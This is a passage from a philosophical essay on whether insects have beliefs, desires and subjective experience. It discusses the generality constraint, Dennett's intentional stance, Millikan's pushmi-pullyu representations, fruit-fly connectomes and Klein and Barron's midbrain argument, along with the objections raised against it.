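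But this defence works for almost any creature. Whenever an animal fails to combine two things, we can say that they belong to separate systems. Clapp and Duhau raise a similar problem for Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They imagine a creature whose inner language is like a phrase book, a list of whole sentences with no parts. It would pass Fodor and Pylyshyn's version of the test trivially, because there is nothing to rearrange. To learn anything about bees from the constraint, we would need an independent way of counting their systems.

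The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf has argued that minds built only from specialised modules can't satisfy the constraint, and so can't support conceptual thought, however flexibly they behave. A concept that belongs to one module can combine only with others in that module, and a further system that could take in concepts from all the modules would no longer be specialised. In *The architecture of higher thought*, Weiskopf (2020) counts free recombination as one of three logically and causally independent properties of a conceptual system. Another is abstraction, which lets us class a caterpillar and a butterfly as the same creature although they look nothing alike. An animal could therefore have some of these properties without the others, and Weiskopf leaves open whether any animals have concepts.

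Elisabeth Camp focuses instead on what prompts recombination. As Clapp and Duhau describe her proposal, an animal can think a thought only if it can do so independently of any particular stimulus. By this standard, a bee that could form every combination in the grid would still fall short if it formed each one only in response to something in front of it. The waiting foragers keep information about a site they can't see, which shows some independence from the flowers, but they act on it only when a dance supplies the cue. A bee that combined two remembered facts without such a cue would meet the standard more clearly.

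### The argument from systematic navigation

In a 2009 chapter on honeybees, Michael Tetzlaff and Georges Rey use recombination as evidence against the objection. They defend realism and the classical view that thinking operates on structured representations, and they reject the view that networks without such structure are enough.

Fodor's classical argument starts from the observation that abilities to think come in groups. For example, anyone who can think that Mary loves John can think that John loves Mary. Fodor calls this systematicity, which is essentially the generality constraint treated as a fact to explain rather than a condition to meet. He explains it by saying that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. Applied to bees, the argument would be that a bee that can handle new pairings of distance and direction probably represents each separately.

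But a representation can have structure without being built like a sentence. The reviewer of *The Philosophy of Animal Minds*, the collection that includes Tetzlaff and Rey's chapter, found the case for bee intelligence impressive but thought that map-like representations could account for all of the chapter's examples. Maps have parts that can be rearranged, within limits. A realist could accept this, since a map inside a bee would still be a real inner state with parts. The objection therefore counts more against an inner language than against beliefs.

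Rey's later work poses a bigger problem for the argument. Knoll and Rey (2017), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Animal Minds*, make a preliminary case for explaining honeybee navigation in terms of states with content, but argue that some ant navigation needs no such explanation. Yet a desert ant's path integration also works for new pairings of distance and direction. If Knoll and Rey are right about the ant, such systematicity alone isn't enough to show that an animal represents anything. They look instead for a certain way of integrating information.

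### Six properties of a language of thought

In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum break the idea of an inner language into six properties that researchers can look for one at a time. They claim that the properties cluster, so that finding some makes the others more likely, but they don't require a language of thought to have all six. The evidence for these properties in bees is mixed.

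1. *Discrete constituents.* It is possible to delete "square" from "pink square object" and leave the rest, but not to delete the shape from a picture of a pink square and leave the colour. The home vector in Le Moël and colleagues' simulation is more like the picture, because a wave with no height (no distance) has no position (no direction) either.
2. *Role-filler independence.* John is the same John whether he loves or is loved. A bee would show this if it used one representation of the hive both as a place to leave and as a place to reach. Carruthers' pair of inferences assumes that it does, but a running home vector could produce the same flights without it.
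3. *Predicate-argument structure.* A predicate applies to a subject and yields something true or false. A bee's memory can be wrong, but so can a map. The bee may have something closer to what the philosopher Joëlle Proust calls feature-based representation, such as "food here now", which has no subject.
4. *Logical operators.* These are symbols for "not", "or" and "if". The desert ants that left an empty food site for another may seem to reason "A or B; not A; so B", but a change in the weights of their stored vectors would be enough.
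5. *Inferential promiscuity.* The animal can use a representation automatically in many inferences. A forager uses what it knows about a site to fly there, to dance and apparently to judge other bees' dances, which is the best evidence bees offer for any of the six. The separate distance measures for dancing and flying count against it.
6. *Abstract content.* The representation leaves out sensory detail, as a symbol for a bottle of no particular shape would. Experiments on whether bees learn "same" and "different" bear on this.

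Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, accepts that some systems of representation in creatures without language have some of the six properties, but doubts that all six go together. Carey finds no good evidence that animals or infants who do not yet speak reason by "A or B; not A; so B". Such evidence is hard to get, as Michael Rescorla's account of a famous dog shows. The dog, following its quarry, reaches a place where three paths lead on, sniffs two without finding the scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. Rescorla thinks the dog could have three maps, one for each path, and shift its confidence to the third as the others fail. The dog would not need a symbol for "or", and the same explanation would work for the ants.

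Carey's objection is a much bigger problem for the claim that the properties cluster than for the claim that bees have beliefs. An animal could store a location, want what is there and fly to it without a symbol for "or".

### What the constraint can decide

If bees can't recombine ideas freely, they think about few things and in few ways. This would show that they have no beliefs only if belief requires concepts in Evans' full sense, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Someone's belief that it will rain here today explains why they don't water the new plants, whether or not they can combine the idea of rain with every other idea they have. The strong constraint is therefore a better test of how flexibly a creature thinks than of whether it has beliefs.

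However, a small amount of recombination does matter for belief, because the bee needs a representation of nectar that can occur both in its record of the place and in its goal. Aguilera Dreyse's worry about the two hives is strongest here, since the record and the goal may belong to separate systems that share no representation of nectar. His worry would be largely answered if, when its colony ran short of water, a bee that had never foraged for water flew straight to a site where it had once come across some.

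## The view that mechanism explains insect behaviour without beliefs

Suppose a bee flew straight to water it had once come across. A neuroscientist might find the neurons that stored the direction, the neurons that responded to the colony's water shortage, and the connections through which the two produced the flight. This mechanism can seem to explain the flight completely, without a belief or a desire.

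People who make this point often fail to distinguish three conflicting claims. Daniel Dennett thinks insects have beliefs, because on his view having beliefs is just behaving in ways we can predict by attributing beliefs. Ruth Millikan thinks simple animals represent the world with single states that both describe it and direct action, so they have no beliefs separate from their desires. A mechanist thinks that once we know the circuit, belief adds nothing to the explanation, whatever the circuit is like.

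### Dennett's predictive stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we predict from its composition and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume that it will work as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will try to get what it wants in light of those beliefs.

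Dennett says the intentional stance works on insects, spiders and even clams. For example, it predicts that a clam that believes there is danger about will keep its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed. The stance also works on thermostats, but not on lecterns. We could say a lectern wants to stay where it is, but we already knew it would stay there, so the description gives us no new predictions.

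In *True Believers*, Dennett is closer to realism than Carruthers takes him to be. Carruthers reads him as holding that there is no fact of the matter about whether the intentional stance is right for a given system. Dennett does say that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but he thinks whether it works is an objective question. He imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street, including the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see this would have missed a real pattern. Bees show a simpler pattern of the same sort, since many different sequences of wingbeats would take a forager to the same flowers.

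Dennett also treats some systems as fuller believers than others. A thermostat has perhaps half a dozen "beliefs", and they are barely about temperature, because the same device could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it differently. If it had more ways of detecting the temperature and more ways of responding to it, it would be harder to use for any other job, and its states would be more definitely about the temperature of the room. A foraging bee can learn where a feeder is from its own flight, from landmarks or from another bee's dance, and it uses the information in several ways. So insects qualify as believers in the same way as thermostats, but by a much wider margin.

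Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would not attribute beliefs or desires to thermostats at all. He asks why we should ever explain an animal's movements by its thoughts and wants when chemical explanations are more general and more precise. His answer is what he calls the unity condition. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many stimuli, and chemistry may not reveal anything that these episodes have in common. They are united because each time the animal does something likely to get it food. Animals make mistakes, so Bennett includes situations that only resemble ones in which food is available. But if an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, the stimulus and the movement already unite the episodes, so we have no reason to mention what it thinks or wants. The same applies to the thermostat.

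### States that describe and direct at once

A grocery list can be a shopping list, which the bag ought to match, or an inventory of what someone has bought, which ought to match the bag. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses this example from Elizabeth Anscombe to introduce the two directions of fit, and proposes that some representations have both. She named these representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

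Millikan's simplest case is the call a hen makes when she finds food, which means both "here's food now" and "come here now and eat". If the call acts on the chicks directly, as Millikan assumes, a chick doesn't have to form the belief that there is food over there, combine it with a desire to eat, and conclude that it should go. Millikan thinks representations that both describe and direct in this way are more primitive than beliefs or desires and probably evolved before them, since a pure description or a pure goal is useless to an animal that can't combine the two.

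None of this makes representation unnecessary, since the hen's call is wrong if there is no food. On Millikan's account, people also have states of this kind. For example, someone's intention to leave at six both directs what they do and gives them a fact about the future to plan around.

Millikan says the honeybee's dance describes and directs at once. She says the same of a bee's memory of where nectar is, assuming the bee uses the memory only to fly there and collect it. That assumption looks false, because foragers also dance about a site, apparently compare other bees' dances with their memory of it, and can remember it overnight without acting on it. Insects may well have single-use states, but the memory of nectar isn't a good example.

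Millikan's theory is a form of teleosemantics, which holds that a state's content depends on the function that evolution or learning has given it. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that adding Millikan's proposal to the core of such theories implies that every representation describes and directs at once. If so, the category couldn't distinguish a chick's representations from a person's, and we would need another way to tell how closely information and action are tied in a given animal.

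### Belief by degrees

In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen start from the philosopher Kim Sterelny's idea that a belief is relevant to many possible actions and tied to none of them. The belief that the sun is shining may lead Harry to go to the beach because he wants a tan, or to stay at home because he wants to avoid skin cancer. Sterelny calls such a state decoupled. Since a state can be tied to one action, a few or very many, Starzak and Newen conclude that states fall on a scale from less to more belief-like.

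They set three conditions for belief, each of which an animal can meet to a greater or lesser extent:

- It has states that carry information, and it can combine them with one another and with different motives.
- Those states have some structure, typically with parts that stand for objects, properties or substances.
- It takes in new evidence, groups it with what it already knows about the same thing, and corrects its information accordingly.

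Learning alone isn't enough for belief. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and lures the predator away. The bird can learn that a particular person is harmless, but once it has identified a predator near the nest, the display is its only response. Learning changes what triggers the display but doesn't give the bird any new way to use the information. Vervet monkeys' representations of eagles, snakes and leopards are likewise tied to particular escape responses, but the monkeys use information about social relations in many ways. The scale therefore applies to particular states of an animal rather than to the whole animal.

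Starzak and Newen's ranking places the ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest at the bottom. The smell of oleic acid triggers the behaviour, and anyone who knows that an ant has detected it can predict roughly what the ant will do. Bees rank above these ants because they learn the sun's local course and store the direction, distance and richness of a food source, but they rank below scrub-jays and rats. Starzak and Newen don't discuss flies or homing ants, though there is enough evidence to place both roughly.

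The taste of sugar influences feeding, egg-laying and foraging in fruit flies, so it isn't tied to a single response. But *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) reports that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons. Because hunger has already altered the sugar signal, a hungry fly doesn't simply combine a neutral signal with a separate desire for sugar. A desert ant's memory of a food site is less closely tied to one motive or action, since ants that find one site empty can take a new shortcut to another.

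| State | What the insect does with it | How belief-like |
|---|---|---|
| Ant detects oleic acid on a corpse | Carries the corpse out | Hardly at all |
| Fly tastes sugar | Several things, but hunger alters the signal at its source | A little |
| Desert ant remembers a food site | Goes there from the nest or from another site | Moderately |
| Honeybee remembers a food site | Flies there, dances, compares other bees' dances, or waits | The most of the four |

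The scale doesn't show where belief begins, and Starzak and Newen think there is no sharp line to find. A more serious problem is that counting uses can mislead. A smoke alarm that also unlocks the doors and calls the fire brigade has three uses for one signal, but it is no closer to having a belief than an ordinary alarm. The important difference is whether the use depends on the animal's current needs, as it does when a bee that has fed still remembers the flowers but stays at home.

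### Wiring diagrams of the fly

Mechanists once had to imagine a complete circuit diagram of an insect's brain, but they now have several for the fruit fly. In *The connectome of an insect brain*, Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) mapped the brain of a larva in its first stage of growth, with 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. They could link 75 per cent of the synaptic sites to a neuron. Most of the rest were on small fragments that would have been very laborious to trace. The circuits with the most loops, in which signals return to the neurons they came from, involve the input and output neurons of the mushroom body, where the larva learns.

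*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* maps the brain of one female fly and stops at the neck. The circuits that move the legs and wings are in the nerve cord, which is similar to our spinal cord. Researchers had mapped the cord separately and matched up only a minority of the neurons that run between it and the brain.

*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes the first map to combine the brain and nerve cord of an adult fly. The brain has about 140,000 neurons and the cord about 20,000. About 1,300 neurons carry signals down from the brain, and about 1,800 carry them up. The map is relevant to Carruthers' dispute with the idea that an insect is a set of modules with no central system. The neurons that drive the fly's muscles and glands mostly take their input from sensory cells in the same part of the body, which creates many local loops. Longer circuits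 link these loops, and the paper reports that brain regions for learning and navigation supervise the longer circuits.

Much of the fly's nervous system is therefore organised as Carruthers' opponents would expect. But it also has regions above the local loops that could combine stored information with goals. We can't tell from the wiring alone whether they do.

### Predicting behaviour from the wiring

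Shiu and colleagues turned the adult brain map into a working model of 127,400 neurons. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires if it reaches −45 millivolts. Otherwise its voltage drifts back to the resting level. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. It excites or inhibits them depending on which chemical messenger it probably releases. The researchers took nearly all the other values from earlier work, left only the strength of a single synapse free, and did not train the model.

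The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired strongly in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it did so in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on how a fly's brain is wired.

Next they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. Over all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. That figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because always guessing "no" would have been right for 92 of the 106 types. On the other 58 predictions, the model was right 84 per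 cent of the time.

The model also predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e suppress feeding, though less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons do. Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e neurons help attract flies to weak salt. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions. Activating the Ir94e neurons reduced the response to a weak sugar solution, but only activating the bitter-sensing neurons abolished the response to a strong one.

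Most of the model's failures have identifiable causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This may be why the model failed on a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also failed on a type called Usnea, which probably relies on neuropeptides, chemical signals that can act far from the synapse. The model leaves out these long-range signals, the fly's internal state, and direct electrical links between neurons. Its connection strengths are fixed, so nothing that happens to the simulated brain changes how it will respond later.

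The model therefore largely lacks hunger and memory, which are what explanations by desire and belief are usually about. Extending the proboscis to sugar is close to a reflex, and hardly anyone would have explained it by a belief. The model is impressive as neuroscience, but it doesn't replace beliefs in any explanation where they had a plausible role. Putting such a model in a virtual body wouldn't change that unless it also gained needs and a memory.

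### The displacement argument

A mechanist can reply that these gaps are temporary. The argument that mechanism displaces belief is about what will remain to be explained once someone has filled them:

1. Everything an insect does results from its physical state and the signals that reach it.
2. A complete description of that state and those signals would therefore explain every movement it makes.
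3. If an explanation is complete, we have no reason to add another cause.
4. The complete description would mention neurons, synapses and chemicals, but not beliefs.
5. So we have no reason to think that insects have beliefs.

The argument would work equally well with "people" in place of "insects". If we had a complete human connectome and knew the brain's chemistry and the effects of past experience, we could explain why someone decided not to water the new plants by describing their neurons, without using the word "belief". By the same reasoning, we would have no grounds for thinking that the person believed it would rain, or that the mechanist believes step 5. Some philosophers are willing to deny that people have beliefs. Anyone who isn't must find a fault in the argument or a relevant difference between people and insects.

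Step 5 does not follow from step 4. A belief would be an *additional* cause only if it were separate from the circuit, and realists think it is a state of the circuit. For example, a list of the activity of all sixteen neurons in Le Moël and colleagues' simulation includes the home vector, even if the list never uses that term.

Neuroscientists rely on such descriptions even when they have the wiring diagram. Winding and colleagues describe the output neurons of the larva's learning centre as representing the learned value of a stimulus, and they identify other neurons that combine learned with innate value. Those descriptions draw on experiments about what the neurons do, since a synapse count doesn't show that a neuron has anything to do with value. So completing the wiring diagram hasn't made talk of content unnecessary, though this doesn't prove that larvae have desires.

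A narrower argument does work, which is that a mechanism can defeat an explanation by belief or desire if the mechanism is simple enough. Bennett quotes Dennett himself as accepting that a much too simple mechanical explanation, once confirmed, counts against the more elaborate one. For example, the behaviour of Smith's mud wasps could be explained without a desire for a finished funnel because of how their building mechanism worked, not merely because they had one.

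This gives the mechanist a possible difference between insects and people, since a human connectome presumably wouldn't show anything so simple behind the decision about the plants. But the mechanist has to establish this difference one behaviour at a time, for example by showing that the waiting foragers respond to a smell and don't use a stored location.

### What a goal label summarises

If the circuit is known and isn't too simple, a mechanist can still ask why anyone should say that the insect has a goal when a list of neurons gives the same predictions. One answer is that the goal summarises the results of many possible interventions, which are hard to see from the list.

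If an experimenter switches the goal of Cruse and Wehner's simulated ant from food site A to site B, the ant should head for B from any position it has tracked correctly. The turns, distances and neural activity will differ each time. Someone with only the list would have to work out each case separately, and might never notice that every route ends at B.

The label is even more useful together with the ant's record of where it is. Suppose an experimenter picks the ant up and puts it down 10 metres to the east, where there are no familiar landmarks. Path integration doesn't register the move. If the recorded position is *p* and the site is at *b*, the ant walks *b* − *p*. But it starts from *p* + *d*, where *d* is the displacement, so it ends at

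(*p* + *d*) + (*b* − *p*) = *b* + *d*,

which is 10 metres east of the food. The goal alone would lead us to expect the ant at *b*. The goal combined with a mistaken record of position predicts the exact error, much as we would explain why a person with a wrong belief about where they were had walked to the wrong place.

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, uses a similar idea to test whether a state represents something to be done. The state must help bring about an outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour. Otherwise it is only a trigger, like a motor neuron that makes a muscle contract. MN9 is a trigger by this standard because all it does is help lift the proboscis, even though many different neurons can make it fire and Shiu and colleagues found that signals for sugar and water reach it through partly separate pathways. The neurons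 that set a fly's goal direction are better candidates for representing something to be done, because the same goal can require turning left or right.

The mechanist's best reply is that the engineering terms "set point" and "position estimate" summarise the same interventions as "desire" and "belief", and people apply them to autopilots without thinking that autopilots have minds. The realist can answer that if an insect's position estimate can be wrong, serves several goals and remains stored when it isn't needed, it already does much of what a belief does. The mechanist then needs a further reason not to call it a belief. Discovering the circuit wouldn't provide one, though the insect's limited ability to recombine what it knows might.

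Bennett also distinguishes whether the bee believes the feeder is to the north from whether the bee contains an item that is that belief, two questions that this exchange tends to merge. Neuroscientists might discover that a bee's information about the feeder is so mixed up with everything else in its brain that no distinct state carries it. That would refute realism about the bee's belief, but Dennett could still say that the bee believes the feeder is to the north, provided that attributing the belief still predicted where the bee would fly.

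## Barron and Klein's case for subjective experience in insects

Barron and Klein's claim that insects have subjective experience is separate from Carruthers' claim about beliefs and desires, and either could be true without the other.

A bee that remembers overnight where some clover is, and flies there the next day because the colony needs nectar, might meet every condition Carruthers sets for belief and desire and still feel nothing. The philosopher Allen-Hermanson (2016), in *Is cortex unnecessary?*, returns to his earlier proposal that insects are "natural zombies", which perceive and act without any experience. He compares them to people with blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can still turn towards objects there and follow them as they move. An insect's senses might work like that all the time.

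In the opposite case, an animal would have experiences but no attitudes. It might feel warm in the sun and cold when the sun went in, without storing any information or pursuing any goal.

Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, mean something very basic by the term. They think an animal can have subjective experience without thinking about its own experiences, being aware of itself as a subject or being able to report anything. They also distinguish the capacity for experience from its contents, and their argument concerns only the capacity:

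1. The vertebrate midbrain is enough to support the capacity for subjective experience, because it builds a single model of the animal's moving body in its surroundings, weighted by the animal's needs.
2. The insect brain does the same job.
3. So insects have the capacity for subjective experience too.

"Midbrain" here is shorthand for the midbrain and neighbouring regions below the cortex, such as the hypothalamus, which monitors the state of the body, and the basal ganglia, which help to select actions.

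The model lets a moving animal distinguish its own motion from the motion of things around it. When a bee turns, everything it sees moves across its eyes in the opposite direction. Suppose it turns left at 100 degrees a second while the image of a wasp moves right at 130. The turn accounts for 100 of those degrees, so the wasp itself is moving right at 30 degrees a second. Each sense carries different information about how the body is moving, so a brain can make this correction more accurately and with less processing in one combined model than separately for each sense. If the model also includes information about hunger, thirst and past experience, the animal can use it to choose what to approach. Klein and Barron adopt the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's idea that such a model gives the animal a unified perspective on the world, and that this perspective makes experience possible.

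### Evidence from people without much cortex

In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, Merker (2007) argues against the usual view that human consciousness depends on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He starts with evidence from Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who treated severe epilepsy by removing parts of the cortex under local anaesthetic and talked with their patients during the surgery. In their 1954 book, which drew on 750 such operations, they reported that removing even large areas of cortex never interrupted a patient's consciousness.

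Penfield and Jasper also sometimes triggered seizures accidentally when they electrically stimulated the cortex. They saw every variety except the complete electrical pattern of absence epilepsy, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds, sometimes while still moving about, then resumes what they were doing with no memory of the gap. They concluded that these lapses of consciousness begin in the upper brainstem.

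The operations are weaker evidence than they seem, because every patient kept a good deal of cortex. They show that consciousness did not depend on the removed parts, but not whether a person could be conscious without any cortex. Merker himself says that massive damage to both sides of an adult's cortex typically leads to a persistent vegetative state. He thinks this may be because the damage disrupts parts of the brainstem that normally receive signals from the cortex.

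Merker's more direct evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who lose most of their cortex before birth and have fluid in its place. He joined an internet group for their parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of its messages, and spent a week with five of the families in October 2004. The children, aged between ten months and five years, smiled, laughed, cried, and responded differently to familiar people. Some parents could lead a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. In the wider group, some children kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or worked switches that started their favourite toys. The children also had absence seizures, which one parent described as the child being "off talking with the angels".

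Most of these children have some cortex left, which might explain what they can do. Merker replies that the remnants often include visual cortex and rarely auditory cortex, yet the children usually hear better than they see. He also cites a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She smiled, and a post-mortem found no neural tissue above the thalamus, a relay in the centre of the brain. These cases make it hard to attribute all of the behaviour to leftover cortex, though it is a separate question whether the behaviour is good evidence of experience.

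### The same jobs in an insect brain

Insect brains look nothing like the vertebrate midbrain, so Klein and Barron compare what the parts do.

| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving body among other things | Superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain | Central complex |
| Registering the body's needs | Hypothalamus and nearby nuclei | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
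| Adjusting responses in light of experience | Sites in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Choosing between competing actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, a large region that connects the others |

Merker had excluded insects in 2007 based on an older description of their nervous systems, inspired by Rodney Brooks's robots. In that description, the brain collects sensory information but local centres along the body select the actions. Klein and Barron call this outdated because small, chemically specific lesions near the central complex can leave an insect unable to initiate behaviour. The effects of these lesions show that the brain has some command over the body, but not that it commands the body through a single model. The many local loops in the fly's wiring diagram also suggest that the older view was partly right.

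They also reject the objection that insect brains are too small. A mouse has about 68 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, far more than a bee, but they argue that neuron count matters only if a brain has too few for the job. Insects use a few neurons for functions that take up whole brain regions in vertebrates. For example, the human nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward, is bigger than an entire bee brain, but bees perform some of its functions with a handful of widely branching cells.

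Their argument excludes some animals that have nervous systems. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and hunt actively, but their sense organs steer the body locally, with no central control. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has a centralised nervous system and can learn, but it has no spatial senses and so can't locate itself among the things around it. When it starves, it moves more and disperses at random, whereas a hungry ant or bee goes back to where it found food before. Klein and Barron deny experience to the jellyfish, the worm, all plants and, as far as they knew in 2016, every existing machine.

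### Whether the midbrain is enough

Hill (2016), in *Insects*, objects that most of Merker's evidence shows only that the midbrain is *necessary* for consciousness. Even if damage to the midbrain makes people unconscious, the midbrain may still need the cortex to produce experience, just as a car needs both fuel and an engine. Only the evidence from the children could show that the midbrain is sufficient, and Hill finds their behaviour too primitive to show this. People with blindsight also turn towards and track objects, though they don't consciously see them. Hill thinks the children's smiles and cries may express unconscious needs and prompt adults to provide care. Adults attribute feelings on slight evidence, even to triangles moving in a film.

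Allen-Hermanson thinks the first premise is "probably not" true and that Klein and Barron have "certainly not" given a compelling case for it. He found that several studies they cite point to a role for the cortex. According to one study of people waking from anaesthesia, "minimal cortical activity is necessary". In another, interfering with the posterior cingulate, a region of cortex near the midline, made a patient lose awareness of their surroundings.

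Klein and Barron answer these points in *Insect consciousness* (2016), a reply to 19 commentaries. They point out that, according to the anaesthesia study, *only* minimal activity was necessary, almost all of it in the anterior cingulate, another region near the midline. Damage to both sides of that region can stop people from speaking or moving, but there is good evidence that they remain conscious. This is a reasonable answer about the anterior cingulate, though it doesn't show that a person could be conscious with no working cortex. The posterior cingulate case is less of a problem for them, because the patient reportedly entered a dream-like state, and a dream is still an experience.

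Klein and Barron respond to blindsight by arguing that a person who loses visual cortex loses visual contents but can still hear, feel and think, so the capacity for experience is intact. This response makes their argument less informative about insects, because they take no position on whether the human midbrain alone can produce any visual experience. If it can't, someone could accept that an insect's visual system resembles the human midbrain and conclude that the insect sees as a blindsighted person does. Allen-Hermanson points this out, and thinks that if their comparison between insect and human brains is right, it may strengthen his case for natural zombies.

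One possible reply is that the cortex took over functions that the midbrain still performs in other animals. Mallatt and Todd Feinberg, who mostly support the case for insects, suggested this, and Klein and Barron consider it worth exploring. An animal that never had a cortex might then have experiences that a human with a damaged one lacks. But the human evidence was supposed to establish what the midbrain can do without the cortex. The more human and insect midbrain functions differ, the less we can learn about bees from the operations and the children.

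*The search for invertebrate consciousness* raises a related difficulty for any argument that starts from a theory of human consciousness. It calls Klein and Barron's approach "theory-heavy" because that approach depends on Merker's theory being right. Human studies best support a demanding set of conditions for experience, which insects may not meet. If we relax the conditions until insects meet them, the human studies no longer show that the conditions are enough for experience.

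### The robot objection

In *Subjective experience in insects*, the biologist Adamo (2016) thinks Klein and Barron's definition is so liberal that it could apply to some modern robots. A robot could have a model of its own body moving through a room, but few people would conclude that it felt anything.

In *No proof for subjective experience in insects*, Cruse and Schilling (2016) argue that, by Klein and Barron's criteria, their network reaCog, which controls a six-legged robot, should have subjective experience. reaCog selects actions, navigates and learns. It also has an internal model of its whole body that it can use to plan ahead and invent new solutions, which they say researchers have not yet found in insects. They see good grounds for saying that reaCog has information available for many tasks, and even some information about itself, but none for saying that it feels anything.

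Klein and Barron could reply that a body model is not enough, because the model they require must also include the animal's needs. But reaCog would meet that requirement if it had a battery gauge and a goal of finding its charger. Klein and Barron also say the relevant functions should be closely tied to biological problems and how evolution solved them. However, a robot that has to find its charger faces much the same problem as a bee that has to find nectar, and it is unclear why a system's history should decide whether it has experiences.

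Their main reply is more general. They concede that nobody can yet explain why any function should come with feeling, but they expect science to close the gap. They also reject the assumption that experience is a sophisticated extra, to be posited only when simpler explanations fail. If insects have it, it may be old and simple. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it gives a sceptic no positive reason to think that a model produces experience. In *Feel or perspective?*, the philosopher Rowlands (2016) points to the same gap when he questions their treatment of "consciousness" and "subjective experience" as equivalent. A model centred on the body gives a robot a perspective in one sense, whether or not it feels anything. Klein and Barron cautiously say that they think experience and a first-person perspective are tightly connected.

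Adamo also objects on evolutionary grounds. Extra neurons are a proportionately greater burden for an insect than for a mammal, so natural selection might not favour neurons for producing experience. If Klein and Barron are right, though, experience needs no extra neurons, because it comes with a model that the insect needs anyway.

### Acting without experience, and navigating without a model

Cruse and Schilling use an experiment with people to show that a function can occur without subjective experience. Participants learned to press a button when they saw a single square, but not when they saw two squares, one on each side of where the single square had been. Then the single square appeared for about 30 milliseconds, followed by the two squares for longer. Participants said they had seen only the two squares, but they pressed the button.

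The participants were conscious throughout, so the experiment is not a counterexample to a claim about capacity. It does show why an insect's behaviour is poor evidence of what it feels, and Klein and Barron agree that no behavioural test could settle the matter alone. In an example they give from Barron's work with Clint Perry, bees faced a visual choice with a reward for the right answer and bitter quinine for the wrong one. The bees did better overall when they could also leave the trial, especially on hard choices. Researchers have interpreted similar results in vertebrates as showing that an animal adjusts its choices to its own certainty. But a bee might leave whenever both options look equally attractive, without representing its own uncertainty.

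Cruse and Schilling also object to the second premise. They point out that Cruse and Wehner's network finds its way with separate memories and no overall model, and they see no evidence that real ants and bees relate arbitrary objects to one another in space. Klein and Barron say that the kind of model they mean can be quite thin, and that the brain may put it together from moment to moment without ever storing it. On this reading, even Cruse and Wehner's simulated ant partly meets the condition, since it combines its position, its current goal and a remembered food site to choose a direction. The contrast with nematodes gives an example of too little integration, but how much an animal needs remains unclear.

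### Key's demand for awareness of processing

Klein and Barron cite studies of selective attention, which have found that flies and bees process some stimuli more strongly than others according to what matters to them. The neuroscientist Key thinks experience depends on computations in which the brain represents its own sensory processing, so attending to a stimulus or representing it would not be enough.

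Klein and Barron answer that a network observing the rest of the brain risks becoming a smaller brain inside the brain, whose awareness would need its own explanation. If Key means only circuits that summarise sensory signals or feed back to earlier stages, insects have them.

Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, later made the demand more precise. On their theory, a brain feels a stimulus only if it has a hierarchy of circuits, called forward models, that predict the results of the brain's own internal processing. They argue that fruit flies can't feel pain because their brains lack the necessary connections. This is a better objection than the demand for an observer, because researchers can check a wiring diagram for the connections. But it depends on their theory, which has the same problem as Merker's. Someone who finds it mysterious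 why a model of the world should feel like anything will probably find it just as mysterious why a model of the brain's processing should.

Merker (2016), who by then was more open to insect sentience, proposed looking for an insect version of absence epilepsy. If an awake insect had brief episodes in which it could perform only automatic behaviour, and otherwise behaved more flexibly, the contrast would resemble the lapses of consciousness in people. He thought this would be about as close as an outside observer could get to demonstrating insect sentience. Someone who accepts natural zombies could still describe the episodes as a temporary loss of flexibility.

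### The dispute since 2025

Opinion has moved towards taking insect experience seriously, although researchers have not agreed on a theory. The 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which relies mainly on behavioural signs, describes a realistic possibility of consciousness in insects. The article *Phenomenal interface theory* accepts that approach for deciding which animals are conscious, but argues that it does not explain how and why they would be. Signs of feeling are also harder to interpret in an animal with a hard body and a short life.

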